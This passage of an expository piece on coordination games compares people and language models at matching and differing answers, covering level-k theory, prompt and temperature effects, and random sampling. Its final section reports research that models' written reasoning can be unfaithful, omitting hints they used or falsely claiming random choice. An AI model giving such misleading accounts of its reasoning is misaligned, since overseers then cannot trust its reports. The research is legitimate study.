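If level 0 players do not think about their partners, their behaviour should not depend on whether the game rewards matching or differing. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested this at the University of East Anglia in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (2014), using the same sets of boxes in several games. Each set had an obvious odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". One group of 80 students played games in which both players wanted to match and games in which both wanted to differ. Another 200 played hide-and-seek.

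| Role | Chose the odd one out of four | Chose the odd one out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to match | 79% | 76% |
| Both want to differ | 23% | 15% |
| Hider | 15% | 9% |
| Seeker | 28% | 25% |
| Random choice | 25% | 12.5% |

The second row is rare evidence about people in Carla's position. When both players wanted to differ, they chose the odd one out nearly as often as they would have by chance, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found no systematic preference among the other boxes. On average, their choices were close to an even spread, which is the best two people can do if they choose independently from the same distribution. Hiders, by contrast, clearly avoided the odd one out.

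Level-k theory with a constant default instead predicts that, whatever the mixture of levels, the odd one out will get at least a third of the choices, averaged over seekers, hiders and players in the game where both want to differ. Because coordinators overwhelmingly chose the odd one out, it must also be the most common choice at level 0. Only seekers should then choose it at level 1, only players in the game where both want to differ at level 2, only hiders at level 3, and all three at level 4. Allowing for mistakes lowers the predicted minimum to 31 per cent with four boxes and 28 per cent with eight, but the actual averages were 22 and 16 per cent.

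Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that level 0 behaviour would have to vary with the player's role to fit these results, which is hard to reconcile with level 0 being non-strategic. They also doubt that the good fit of Crawford and Iriberri's model is much evidence for it, because by their count plausible versions of the model could have accounted for 7 of the 18 patterns that hiders and seekers might have produced.

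Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replies that even a naive player can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding, so there is no reason to expect the same default in both. He adds that people often use team reasoning in pure coordination games. If the coordinators chose "love" because "take the odd one out" is a good rule for both players, their choices do not reveal what anyone would do by default, and the test cannot use them as a baseline. He also objects to counting the 18 patterns as equally likely, since theories without this step-by-step reasoning have trouble explaining why seekers favour the third box more than hiders do. He recommends looking for a hybrid of team reasoning and level-k theory.

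The reply keeps level-k theory viable for hide-and-seek but makes it harder to test. If the default can change from game to game, researchers need a way to find out what it is in each one, or the theory can fit almost anything. The obvious way is to observe pickers, and with the four boxes, Wolff's pickers did not behave as Crawford and Iriberri had assumed.

But Wolff also found a sign that beliefs about the default change with the game. He asked several groups to estimate how often the 405 pickers, who had played no game, had clicked on each box. People who had just played a coordination game with the same boxes put the share for B at 50 per cent on average, while people who had just played a game in which both players wanted to choose different boxes put it at 37 per cent. The true figure was 38 per cent. Trying to match may make B seem like everyone's first thought, which would help players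 coordinate on it even if each of them were only predicting what others pick.

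## Experiments with language models under the three incentives

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues gave people and language models the same twelve questions in picking, coordination and divergence tasks. They asked for a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait.

The 301 people lived in the United States and joined through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Of these, 105 picked, 99 tried to match and 97 tried to differ. Everyone earned $1 and could win a $1 bonus. Pickers had a 50% chance of the bonus if all their answers were valid, while the others won it by matching or differing on one question. To discourage people from using a chatbot, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and tracked how often they left the survey's browser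 tab.

The 16 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered each question 50 times in each task, for a total of 28,800 answers. The models had no memory of their earlier answers, so any two answers from the same model could be treated as coming from two independent copies. The prompts promised a reward for success, but the models, unlike the human participants, received nothing.

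| Agreement rate | People | Copies of one model | Pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing pays | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

In every task, copies of each of the 16 models agreed with each other more often than people did, although the difference was not statistically significant for one small DeepSeek model in the matching task. Pairs of different models also agreed more often than people did, so being copies of the same model explains only part of the agreement.

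### Whether people or models respond more

All three groups moved in the rewarded direction. Which of them moved furthest depends on the measure.

| Strategic adjustment | People | Copies of one model | Pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase when matching pays | 17 points | 14 points | 16 points |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| Decrease when differing pays | 10.5 points | 31 points | 28 points |
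| Share of baseline agreement removed | 75% | 53% | 76% |

When matching was rewarded, people's agreement rate rose by the most percentage points and the copies' rate by the fewest, but this order reverses when the groups are ranked by the share of the possible gain they achieved. Copies already agreed 58 per cent of the time, so they could gain only 42 points, and they gained a third of them. People could gain 86 points and gained a fifth.

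When rewarded for giving different answers, copies of the same model reduced their agreement rate by three times as many percentage points as people did, but people reduced theirs by a larger share of its baseline. Pairs of different models reduced their agreement rate by about the same share as people, and by almost as many percentage points as copies.

For someone who needs varied answers, the match rates themselves matter more than any measure of adjustment, and by that standard people did far better than the models. People's average match rate was close to the lowest possible. Independent players who share a distribution must match at least one time in twelve on months and one time in 26 on letters, so they would average about 1 per cent over the twelve questions even if they never matched on the other ten.

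### Differences between the models

The averages combine models that behaved very differently.

| Agreement rate between copies | Picking | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 66% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 65% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
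| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 37% | 74% | 21% |

Google's Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers more than 90 per cent of the time, whatever the prompt rewarded. The incentive may not have affected its answers, or the model may have always named one common flower when rewarded for matching and one rare flower when rewarded for differing, which would produce the same agreement rates. When differing is rewarded, including this model raises the average agreement rate from 23 to 27 per cent.

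Agreement between copies of the same model fell from its baseline by 83 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 80 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, larger proportional drops than among people. The copies still matched about three times as often as people did, because they had started from much higher rates.

Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 agreed with themselves less often when the prompt told them to match than when it only asked them to pick. All three would have matched more often by giving their default answers. The other twelve models, excluding Gemma, agreed with themselves more often when told to match.

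Pairs of models that often agreed when picking also tended to agree more often than other pairs in the games, both when trying to match and when trying to differ.

### Changes to the prompt besides the incentive

Something other than the reward may have made Claude 4 Sonnet agree less, because the picking prompt differs from the other two in several ways, any of which could affect the answer. The picking prompt only asks the model to name any city in the world. The coordination prompt says that another LLM (large language model) is also choosing a city and that a reward depends on choosing the same one. It then adds "Think thoroughly before you answer."

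The request to think obviously had some effect. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 wrote almost no reasoning over their 600 answers in the picking task, but each wrote between about 2,500 and 4,000 sentences of reasoning in the coordination task. A model that considers several candidates before answering may choose different ones on different occasions, which could lower agreement regardless of what the reward was for.

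Written reasoning cannot explain every adjustment, though. GPT-4o wrote almost no reasoning in any of the three tasks, yet its agreement rate was 54 per cent when picking, 74 per cent when rewarded for matching and 39 per cent when rewarded for differing.

The coordination and divergence prompts make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the few words specifying whether the same name or different names will earn the reward. From coordination to divergence, the agreement rate fell by 27.5 percentage points for people, 45 for copies and 44 for pairs of different models. As a share of the coordination rate, the drop was 89 per cent for people, 62 for copies and 83 for different models, so the ranking still depends on the measure.

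Every model except Gemma agreed less when rewarded for differing than when rewarded for matching. The gap for Claude 4 Sonnet was 53 points, larger than the average, so it evidently responded to the incentives.

This comparison leaves out the default, so it shows how far the incentive can move the agreement rate but not how much of the models' matching would have happened anyway. A better baseline would be a picking prompt that also asked the models to think thoroughly and mentioned a partner whose answer did not affect the reward.

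The human tasks have a milder version of the same problem, because no group was told to think harder than another. Pickers read nothing about a partner, while the other groups saw a reminder above every question to match or differ from their partner's answer.

### The answers that models abandoned

The incentive also changed which answers were common. The next table pools the answers of all 16 models. Its last two columns use the five most common answers in each task to estimate how often two answers drawn from the pool would agree.

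| Question | Commonest when picking | Commonest when matching pays | Agreement when picking | Agreement when matching pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 26% | 64% |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%), A (46%) | 13% | 47% |
| City | Tokyo (45%), Paris (39%) | Paris (53%), New York (27%) | 36% | 37% |
| Athlete | LeBron James (68%) | LeBron James (37%), Lionel Messi (34%) | 48% | 29% |

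The number 1 rose from 5.8 per cent of the models' answers when they were picking to 78.8 per cent when they were rewarded for matching. Ballestero and colleagues take this as a sign of Schelling salience, and it is hard to explain otherwise. The best answer for matching a picker would have been 7, which the models gave six times as often as 1 when picking, but 1 is the only answer that the rule "take the smallest" allows.

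But the experiment had no guessing task, so it cannot rule out that models wrongly expected others to pick 1. The models may also have learned the answer from text about focal points, since 1 is the standard example. A model that recalls what people say in such games doesn't need to search for a rule, but its answer would still be strategic because it gives that answer only when the goal is to match.

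The models could choose a letter by more than one rule, since A is the first letter of the alphabet and E is the most common letter in English text. Their answers divided almost evenly between A and E.

With cities, the pooled agreement rate barely changed, even though many of the answers were different. Tokyo fell from 45 to 8 per cent, and New York, which had not been among the five most common answers, rose to 27 per cent. A picker and a matcher drawn from the pool would agree about 25 per cent of the time, well below the rate for two pickers or two matchers.

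The models agreed less on an athlete when they were trying to match each other. LeBron James made up two-thirds of the answers when nothing depended on agreement, but with an incentive to match, many answers shifted to Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo or Michael Jordan. Perhaps some models looked for the most famous athlete in the world and others for the most famous in America.

People also used cues that the models did not. When matching was rewarded, 36 per cent of people named November, compared with 11 per cent of pickers. The survey ran on 24 November, so many of them probably chose the current month. The models answered January half the time.

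People and models may coordinate badly with each other, even where each group does well alone, because they use different cues. When trying to match on a car manufacturer, 47 per cent of people said Ford and 23 per cent said Toyota, while 98 per cent of the models' answers were Toyota. At these rates, two people would agree about 30 per cent of the time and two models about 96 per cent, but a person and a model would agree only about 24 per cent of the time.

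### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

In a paper that first appeared in January 2026, Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in the 2010 experiments. Each city had fourteen questions, each with a fixed list of options. The models did picking, guessing and coordination tasks but no divergence task.

The main analysis pools seven models whose weights are public: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. This mixed group agreed more than people did when picking, but the difference was smaller in the other tasks. When coordinating, the models agreed about as much as people in Amsterdam but clearly less than people in Nottingham.

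The models look better in the results for single families. The table gives the normalised coordination index, and its human figures differ slightly from those in the original paper.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
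| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People's index was 0.73 higher when coordinating than when picking in Amsterdam, and 0.98 higher in Nottingham. The increases for both families of models were at most 0.29, so the models agreed almost as much when they had no reason to match as when they did.

The guessing results are harder to interpret. The Llama models agreed less when guessing than when picking, which is odd if their guesses were predictions of the most common pick. But the prompt, which was to guess what another LLM "chooses", did not specify that the other LLM was only picking, and could reasonably be read to mean that it was guessing too. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the models relied on secondary or Schelling salience when they tried to match.

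### Where the models missed what people saw

The gap in Nottingham was widest on three questions. In one, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

Another offered the chance to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. Most people who wanted to match chose money, and their index was 4.33 out of 5. The models' most common choice was chocolate, and their index was 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when picking.

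The third set of options was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People converged on Florida, but the models tended to choose the first option. In some responses, the stated reason was that another LLM would probably do the same. This rule works poorly when the order changes, as it did here because Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options.

The experiments used only three option orders per question, however, with 30 runs in each. A model that always chose the first of five options would give the same answer in any two runs that shared an order, and sometimes by chance in runs that did not. If the index pools all 90 runs, such a model would score about 2.3 on average without preferring any option. If the options were reshuffled for every run, it would score about 1. An unknown part of the models' high scores, including those for picking, may therefore come from the order of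 the list.

### The "culture" prompt and longer reasoning

Aharon and colleagues also added advice to the prompts. Telling the models to choose the option most unlike the others, or describing several properties that make an option stand out, did little to improve the mixed group's results. With a "culture" prompt, the group did much better, matching or outperforming people in both cities. In the Nottingham coordination task, the researchers used this prompt to tell the model that it and its partner were both human beings from Nottingham, and that it should decide by what people from there would like to do or have.

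The effect is clearest for the days of the week. With the culture prompt, nearly every answer was Saturday night. The index reached 4.74 for coordinating but also 4.67 for picking, so the prompt had mostly changed the default answer.

The Qwen models followed the same pattern. With the culture prompt, their index was 2.47 for picking and 2.31 for coordinating in Nottingham, and 2.98 and 2.80 in Amsterdam. They agreed more than before in every task, but an incentive to match no longer increased agreement. The Llama models also agreed more in every task, and they still did slightly better at coordinating than at picking, with 2.66 against 2.48 in Nottingham and 2.59 against 2.34 in Amsterdam. The prompt gave the models a shared identity, a human partner and a criterion for choosing all at once, so the improvement does not show that they had lacked knowledge of Nottingham.

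Local knowledge could also be a hindrance. When one question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing, while many models tended to choose 1979, the only prime number. Given the culture prompt and plenty of room to reason, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

The researchers ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes worsened it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Consistent with this, Ballestero and colleagues found that models designed to reason at length before answering were no better than other models at matching, although they were better at differing.

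People and GPT-oss-120B coordinated in different ways, so mixing their answers lowered the coordination index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone. The culture prompt reduced these drops to 0.09 and 0.49.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players each have a square on a board, and each separately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player earns its value. If not, both lose a fifth of its value. A natural rule is to give each disc to the nearer player, and GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that follows this rule. When it was paired with recorded human choices, the joint total was about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people and minus 42 for two players who claim everything. In this game, unlike the choice between X and Y with unequal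 payoffs, a player can follow the rule and still get some of the discs.

### Reconciling the two experiments

Models matched much more often than people in one experiment and less often in part of the other. The choice of partners explains some of this difference. Ballestero and colleagues get their highest matching rate, 72 per cent, by pairing copies of the same model, while pairs of different models matched 53 per cent of the time. In Nottingham, the mixed group of seven models did worse than people, but the Llama models alone did better. The choice of partners can't be the whole explanation, because different models still matched more often than people on the open questions, by 53 per cent to 31.

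Fixed lists probably raise agreement among people and lower it among models. A human index of 2.18 on a question with five options means an agreement rate of about 44 per cent, compared with 31 per cent on the open questions. Models share strong favourites on open questions. Toyota accounted for 92 per cent of their answers even when they were only picking a car manufacturer. A list can leave out the favourite, and its order may distract a model from the options themselves. Ballestero and colleagues chose open questions partly to avoid such effects.

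The human groups also differed. People in Nottingham shared a city, and some of the options were activities or prizes they could expect to feel similarly about. The Americans were about 47 years old on average and knew only that their partner was another survey participant.

These two papers differ in several ways at once, so their results don't show how much each difference matters. Giving the same models both an open question and a list, and pairing them both with copies of themselves and with different partners, would separate the effects. An earlier experiment compared the two question formats with people, who favoured Ford when they could name any car manufacturer but Ferrari when they chose from a list of five.

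### Tests on models of 2026

Several later experiments used newer models in related games, but they did not repeat the three tasks with the same questions.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), which covers 25 models in 38 games, offers the loosest comparison. Coordination rates were fairly similar across models, between 0.62 and 0.85, while rates of cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. But the options had arbitrary labels, and the players met repeatedly and saw what had happened in earlier rounds, so they could have coordinated through experience with a partner, without relying on salience.

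In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested copies of 13 models in games played only once. They told each copy that the other player was running the same model. They rotated the labels so that a habit of taking the first option would not look like coordination. They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff from the worst symmetric equilibrium (random choice, in a pure matching or differing game).

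Most of the small open-weight models did better at matching than at differing. When rewarded for differing, three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5, far worse than random choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game.

That last score is higher than two identical, independent players can achieve in a game of differing, where they can do no better than choose at random. Something must have distinguished the copies, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. This would let them follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". The result shows that a newer model can use a difference in roles, but Carla and her partner have no roles. The experiment also had no picking task, so the scores do not show what the models would have answered by default.

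Yuan, Fang and colleagues (September 2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found that giving copies of a model roles was not enough to make them coordinate. Two copies had to collect eight balls from a table within ten steps. In one version, a copy could take a ball only if the other chose a different one. With randomness in the output switched off, the copies never finished, whether or not the prompt called one the leader and the other the follower. They chose the same ball, detected the collision, and changed their choices in the same way.

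Asking each copy to predict the other's choice helped when they had to take different balls but made them less successful when they had to take the same one. If several balls seemed equally obvious, the copies sometimes made different predictions and chose different balls. The prompt that worked for both versions asked each copy to infer from the scene whether the balls had to be shared out, and then to take the part its role implied.

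Different models can fail to match because their defaults differ. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to say which. The players share a reward of 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, which is free, or let Bob see the animal, which reduces their payoff by 5. They have not agreed on what the light means. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, signalling earns 0 on average, while letting him look guarantees 5.

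Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, which let it coordinate with itself. In one game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini turned the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each had described its reading as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5.

In another of these games, the models wrote programs to choose a lever, and players could match by choosing either the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six attempts. Either rule would have worked if both players had used it, as with the famous women and the only man in the experiment with photographs.

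Greater reasoning effort had mixed effects here too. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 let Bob look more often, but some smaller models did so less often. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose this safe option much less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of what the light meant could have used that information to earn the full 10. GPT-5.2 went from letting Bob look about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. Instead, it almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so its copy could learn nothing from the light.

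## Why language models struggle to give different answers

When rewarded for giving different answers, copies of one model gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with only 3.5 per cent for people. The models might have had too few answers to choose from, been bad at choosing at random, been too much alike, or reasoned badly about the task. Ballestero and colleagues ran follow-up tests of these explanations and analysed what the models wrote before they answered.

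### Long lists and random choices

A model that could produce only four city names would often match its copy, however it chose among them. To check whether models had so few options, Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers to each question, or every possible answer for months and letters. When asked for 100, the models typically gave more than 90 valid answers. Even the shortest lists, from a small DeepSeek model asked for athletes, averaged 57, so the models did not lack options.

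The researchers then showed each copy its own list and told it to choose one answer uniformly at random. Copies of the same model agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half their rate in the divergence task. Pairs of different models agreed 4 per cent of the time, down from 9. The models could therefore have done much better in the divergence task by making a list and choosing from it. The test doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, because the new prompt gave the model a long list and also dropped the request to think thoroughly.

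Even a 12 per cent match rate is far above chance. Copies that chose with equal probability from 100 answers, or from all the months or letters, would match about 2 per cent of the time on average.

In another comparison, one copy was told to choose at random from its list while the other did the divergence task as before. Their answers matched only 4 per cent of the time, less often than those of two copies both trying to choose at random. A copy told to choose at random seems to favour different answers from a copy trying to be different, so giving two copies different instructions makes their answers less likely to match, even if neither copy chooses randomly.

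Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* how strong such favourites can be. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78 per cent of the answers were 42. When the range was 1 to 10, 97 per cent were 7. When they added "Do not pick 42" to the first request, 52 per cent of the answers were 37. Copies that try to differ by avoiding the obvious answer may likewise move together to the next favourite.

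Much of the problem seems to come from instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues asked models to produce answers in stated proportions and measured what share of the answers would have to change to fit the request. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, this share rose from 24 per cent before instruction tuning to 44 per cent after the last stage. In a family of Qwen models, the share rose from 20 to 54 per cent after instruction tuning, but was 17 per cent after extra training on other text instead.

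*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds partial support for the idea that the tuning data passed on human habits. Tuned models avoid the ends of a range, as people do when they want a number to look spontaneous. But the models' favourites matched people's only for numbers from 1 to 10, where both prefer 7.

Some newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when asked in English, but gave the same answer every time when asked in Chinese. Qwen-3.6 chose almost uniformly in both languages on one task with many options. The 12 per cent figure comes from older models and may not hold for newer ones.

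Users can also make the random choice outside the model. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* recommends drawing the number with an ordinary random number generator and passing the result to the model. For example, a copy of the model could list 100 cities, and a separate program could pick one.

Yet poor randomisation can't account for every failure to differ. In the games run by Sinishaw and colleagues, each copy wrote down a probability for every option and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from those probabilities, so no copy had to make a random choice. The three Gemma models that did far worse than random choice must therefore have put most of the probability on the same options as their copies, which is a mistake in strategy. Jang and colleagues report that GPT-4o could describe a requested distribution almost perfectly even though it could not sample from it, so having to write down probabilities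 need not be an obstacle, at least for larger models.

### Raising the temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and a program then draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

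Suppose a model answers blue, red or green with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, so that two copies agree at a rate of 0.38. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of blue rises to 66 per cent and the agreement rate to 0.50. At a temperature of 2, the probability of blue falls to 42 per cent and the agreement rate to 0.35, close to the minimum of one-third for three colours. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of blue approaches 100 per cent and the agreement rate approaches 1.

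Raising the temperature does much less to vary a model's answers when one answer is overwhelmingly likely. If blue is a million times as likely as red at a temperature of 1, it is still a thousand times as likely at 2. Jang and colleagues calculated that for some of their requests, GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but users can set it no higher than 2.

Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest settings raised agreement between copies in all three tasks. At the highest settings, agreement was lower in all three, but the differences were not statistically significant. Whatever the temperature, people were better than the models at giving different answers and worse at giving matching ones.

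The test may understate the effect of temperature because it had to exclude models whose answers became unintelligible at extreme settings. Temperature has a large effect on those models, though not a useful one. Users also face a trade-off, since a setting that helps copies of a model give different answers will tend to make them worse at giving the same answer.

### Telling a model who its partner is

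The original prompts described the partner only as "another LLM". In one variation, Ballestero and colleagues told the model that its partner was a person using an identical copy of it. In another, they told it that its partner was a person and didn't mention any model.

| What the prompt said about the partner | Change in agreement when matching pays | Change in agreement when differing pays |
|---|---|---|
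| A person using an identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| A person | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |

None of these average effects was statistically significant, but models that do not reason at length before answering improved substantially when the prompt said that the partner was using a copy. These models had been worse at giving different answers to begin with. The overall change was only 2 points, so the reasoning models cannot have gained much on average.

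In theory, telling a model that its partner is using a copy of it should help the two give different answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes players who expect similar players to change strategy along with them. Exact copies that reason this way will play the best strategy they can all share, which is to choose uniformly at random when they are rewarded for differing. The models mentioned randomness more often in their written reasoning after the prompt said that the partner was using a copy. Reasoning models gained little from this information, possibly because they are bad at choosing at random even when they decide to.

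A model could also try to predict a copy's choice, but this works poorly when the two need to choose differently. Yuan and colleagues asked copies to predict which ball the other would take. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when both had to take the same ball, but only about 30 per cent when they had to take different ones. In the second case, the other copy is also trying to avoid the ball it expects the first to take.

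Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that information about a shared identity can hurt models when they need to give different answers. Their experiment can't test this because they gave every model that information.

The results for human partners need caution for a different reason, because Ballestero and colleagues measured how often copies of a model agreed with each other even when the prompt said that the partner was a person. If all the copies switched from Toyota to Ford, people's favourite car manufacturer, they would be responding sensibly to the prompt, but the measure would not change.

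### Fifty human personas

Giving each copy of a model a different character might help them give different answers. Ballestero and colleagues drew 50 of their human participants at random, described each one's age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and education, and told 14 models to answer as those people would. One copy might be told to answer as a 31-year-old male teacher, and its partner as someone much older with a different job.

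Personas moved the models' agreement rates closer to people's, but copies of the same model with personas still matched significantly more often than people did when rewarded for giving different answers. In pairs drawn from all the models, personas did not help the models give different answers and made them worse at giving the same answer.

Giving two copies of a model different personas can make their answers differ only if the personas affect the answer. A model may give an older nurse and a young teacher different favourite foods but name the same unusual city for both. Personas also do little to make each copy less predictable. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same survey question 50 times, GPT-4o gave an identical answer every time in 57 per cent of cases. Varied answers must then come almost entirely from differences between personas, and five facts about a person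 may not create enough differences. Jang and colleagues got more variation by also changing the wording of the question and the order of the options.

### What the models wrote before answering

Many of the models wrote out some reasoning before they answered. This text may indicate why a model chose its answer, and Ballestero and colleagues analysed it in two ways.

For the first analysis, the researchers split the text into sentences and kept those containing words such as "popular", "obscure" or "random". Another program turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers also made lists for example sentences expressing six ideas: choosing or avoiding what is salient, what is obscure, and randomness. They then assigned each sentence from the models to the idea it most resembled.

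In the picking task, most of these sentences favoured salient answers, and in the coordination task even more did. In the divergence task, most were about obscurity. This fits the incentives, but the method may confuse an aim with its opposite. For example, two of its example sentences are "I should choose the most popular alternative" and "I should avoid the most popular alternative", which differ by only one word. The method also treats each sentence separately, so it can't show whether a model considered an idea and then dropped it.

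The second analysis used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It read each complete text and assigned it to one of eight categories:

- Four kinds of salience: primary, secondary, higher-order (what someone using secondary salience would choose) and Schelling
- Obscurity, or choosing something rare
- Higher-order obscurity, or avoiding the rare answers that others will think of
- Randomisation
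- None of these

In the picking task, the most common categories were primary salience and none. In the coordination task, they were secondary and Schelling salience, and in the divergence task, they were the two kinds of obscurity. The share of texts in the relevant strategic categories was 68 percentage points higher in both the coordination and divergence tasks than in the picking task. The agreement rate changed by only 14 points in the coordination task, which rewarded matching, and 31 points in the divergence task, which rewarded differing.

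The 68 points do not mean that most of the strategic adjustment was invisible in the answers, because the two measures are on different scales and a model may reason about its partner but still give its default answer, such as Toyota.

Some of the rise must also come from differences between the prompts. Several models wrote almost nothing when picking, so the judge had no strategy to find. A model told to think thoroughly about a game could write a paragraph about its partner whether or not the paragraph affected its answer.

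### Agreeing on what is obscure

When the models were rewarded for answering differently from a partner, their stated aim was often to choose something rare. This works well against a partner who answers by default, but when both players do it, they can choose the same rare answer. The table pools the answers of all 16 models and estimates agreement from the five most common answers in each task.

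| Question | Commonest when picking | Commonest when differing pays | Agreement when picking | Agreement when differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar (17% each) | 36% | 6% |
| Colour | Blue (78%) | Teal (27%) | 61% | 11% |
| Month | January (23%) | September (30%) | 15% | 14% |
| Letter | A (27%) | Q (33%) | 13% | 15% |

Looking for a rare answer worked fairly well for cities and colours, which have many. It didn't help with letters, where Q rose from 10 per cent of answers in the picking task to 33 per cent in the divergence task, and two answers from the pool were slightly more likely to match than in the picking task. At least six of the 16 models must have answered Q for its share to reach 33 per cent.

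People seem to have relied less on choosing rare answers. When they were rewarded for giving different answers, their most common letter was still A, but only 7 per cent chose it. Their most common city was Oslo, at 3 per cent.

A model's reasoning can therefore be correct but too incomplete to prevent a match. Deciding to "choose an obscure city" rules out Paris but leaves thousands of cities. If the model then picks Ulaanbaatar because it tends to produce that name whenever the text calls for an obscure city, its copies will share that tendency. Primary salience then affects the outcome after the strategic reasoning ends, by determining which rare answer the model produces first.

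Higher-order obscurity has the same weakness. The judge's instructions describe it with phrases like "uncommon, but not too rare". Kyoto fits that description well, and it was as common an answer as Ulaanbaatar.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

This explanation assumes that the text is related to how the model chose its answer. One of several reasons for caution is that some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and in those cases Ballestero and colleagues analysed the summary. A summary might include the conclusion that an answer is obscure but omit the ten cities that the model considered first.

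The judge is also a language model. The researchers did not tell it which task a text came from, but it could infer this when a text discussed how to avoid matching a partner. Their instructions also listed typical words for each category, such as "rare" and "niche" for obscurity, so the judge may have responded to vocabulary more than to the argument. Asking people to classify a sample of the same texts would help show how much the results depend on the judge.

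A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its answer, even if the text is complete and correctly classified. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the text. If the reasoning is unfaithful, the prompt affects the answer directly and the text is a justification. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

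*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites research suggesting that the reasoning they write tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task well. Naming a month takes no reasoning, so a model could settle on September and then write several paragraphs about it. Working out what a partner will say is harder, so the written reasoning may matter more there.

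Language models' claims to have chosen at random are especially doubtful. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), two DeepSeek models sometimes wrote that they were choosing at random between two options. On a measure where random choices would score about 50 per cent, those answers scored between 65 and 98 per cent. A judge that accepted the models' statements would have classified the answers as randomisation.

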